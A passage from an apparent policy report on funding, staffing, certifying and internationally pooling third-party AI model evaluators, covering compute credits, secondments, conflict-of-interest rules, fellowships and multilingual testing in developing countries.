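A public body could hand out the credits instead. When the NAIRR pilot began, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social impacts. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists memo, proposed a larger arrangement led by two American research agencies. AI companies would contribute credits and model access. In return, government-funded researchers would work on problems the companies face in selling AI and give them early access to the results.

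The proposal would give companies a reason to contribute, but it would also influence what the researchers studied. It is a reasonable way to pay for better security technology. Evaluators, however, would need a separate supply of credits that did not require them to work on what the donors wanted.

### Borrowed specialists

Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit work that nobody on it understands. Few small evaluators can afford this. If three of them each needed a pathogen expert for four months a year, hiring one each at $450,000 would cost $1.35 million in total, and each expert would be idle for most of the year. Sharing one expert would save $900,000, as long as the evaluators needed the expert at different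 times.

One way to share staff is secondment, in which an employer lends someone to another organisation for a fixed period. AISI's advertisement mentions secondment as a way to join. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and eligible non-profits for an initial period of up to two years. AI companies cannot lend staff under this law, which avoids a conflict of interest but excludes many of the people who know frontier models best.

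Security rules also limit staff sharing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level of vetting usually requires ten. Not every post needs clearance, but a foreign specialist who could start at METR next month might have to wait years to work on AISI's most sensitive tests.

Another risk of borrowing staff from a developer is that they may hesitate to criticise it if they expect to return. The host could pay their salaries and exclude them from any assessment of their employer. Kalkar and colleagues would also exclude evaluators who own shares in the assessed company or whose immediate family do. These rules work well for a specialist who can spend the secondment testing other companies' models.

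### Training and certification

Training more evaluators would reduce the need to borrow them. Kraprayoon also proposed an American fellowship that would give doctoral students and recent graduates money, computing power and placements at government laboratories. Other fellows would manage small, fast research grants. The programme, including the grants, would cost about $40 million a year, although it could start as a pilot for $5 million to $10 million. By comparison, the American government's AI testing centre has an annual budget of only $10 million. The fellows would also need several years to become experienced evaluators.

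*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well. Most agreed that evaluators need technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience of managing risk, but they disagreed about how much of each and who should certify it. The paper recommends separate certificates for different specialities, since checking a bank's lending system takes different knowledge from checking a social media algorithm.

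Kalkar and colleagues propose testing evaluators' skill directly, with a professional certificate that evaluators renew regularly and tests modelled on those for forensic laboratories. Examiners could sometimes slip a test case into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them. This would reveal more than a written examination, but someone has to pay to create models with realistic hidden faults.

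NTIA warned that strict credentials could reduce the supply of evaluators and raise prices, and this is a serious concern while so few people can do the work. A certifying body could address it by accepting anyone who passes a practical test, whatever their degree or previous employer. That would also help people from outside the small group of evaluators and developers enter the profession.

### Pooling in developing countries

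Sharing could help developing countries most. Dias reports that about 75% of the world's AI chip clusters are in the United States and that only 33 countries have data centres able to train or run AI. Renting chips through Google's cloud service costs from about $500 to $64,000 a month. Dias's research included interviews with 20 people who work in assurance in Asia, Latin America and Africa. Dias suggests that countries with similar needs pool their computing and test data, and that richer countries lend experts and computing time. A planned United Nations fund for AI could pay for some of this.

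Countries have already shared testing work. In 2025, government bodies from Singapore, Kenya, Japan, Britain and several other places tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They checked whether the models would breach privacy or help with violent crime, among other harms. They concluded that safeguards were weaker in languages other than English and that machine translation of test data was not good enough. Finding fluent speakers of all ten languages would not have been easy for any participant alone.

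Tests shared between countries still need local work. A standard American benchmark for social bias does not cover caste discrimination, so evaluators in India had to revise its questions, check them with local people, translate them into seven languages and develop new ways of scoring. Countries in a region could share software and computers while each paid for its own questions.

Data laws can also prevent evaluators from sharing computers. Some African countries require companies to keep personal data within the country, so a Kenyan evaluator may not be able to send test data to a cheaper shared computer in another country. AICE Africa, a Kenyan organisation, has trained AI on data without moving the data off local devices, but Dias describes this method as difficult and expensive. Governments that want a regional test centre may need to agree on data rules before they buy the computers.
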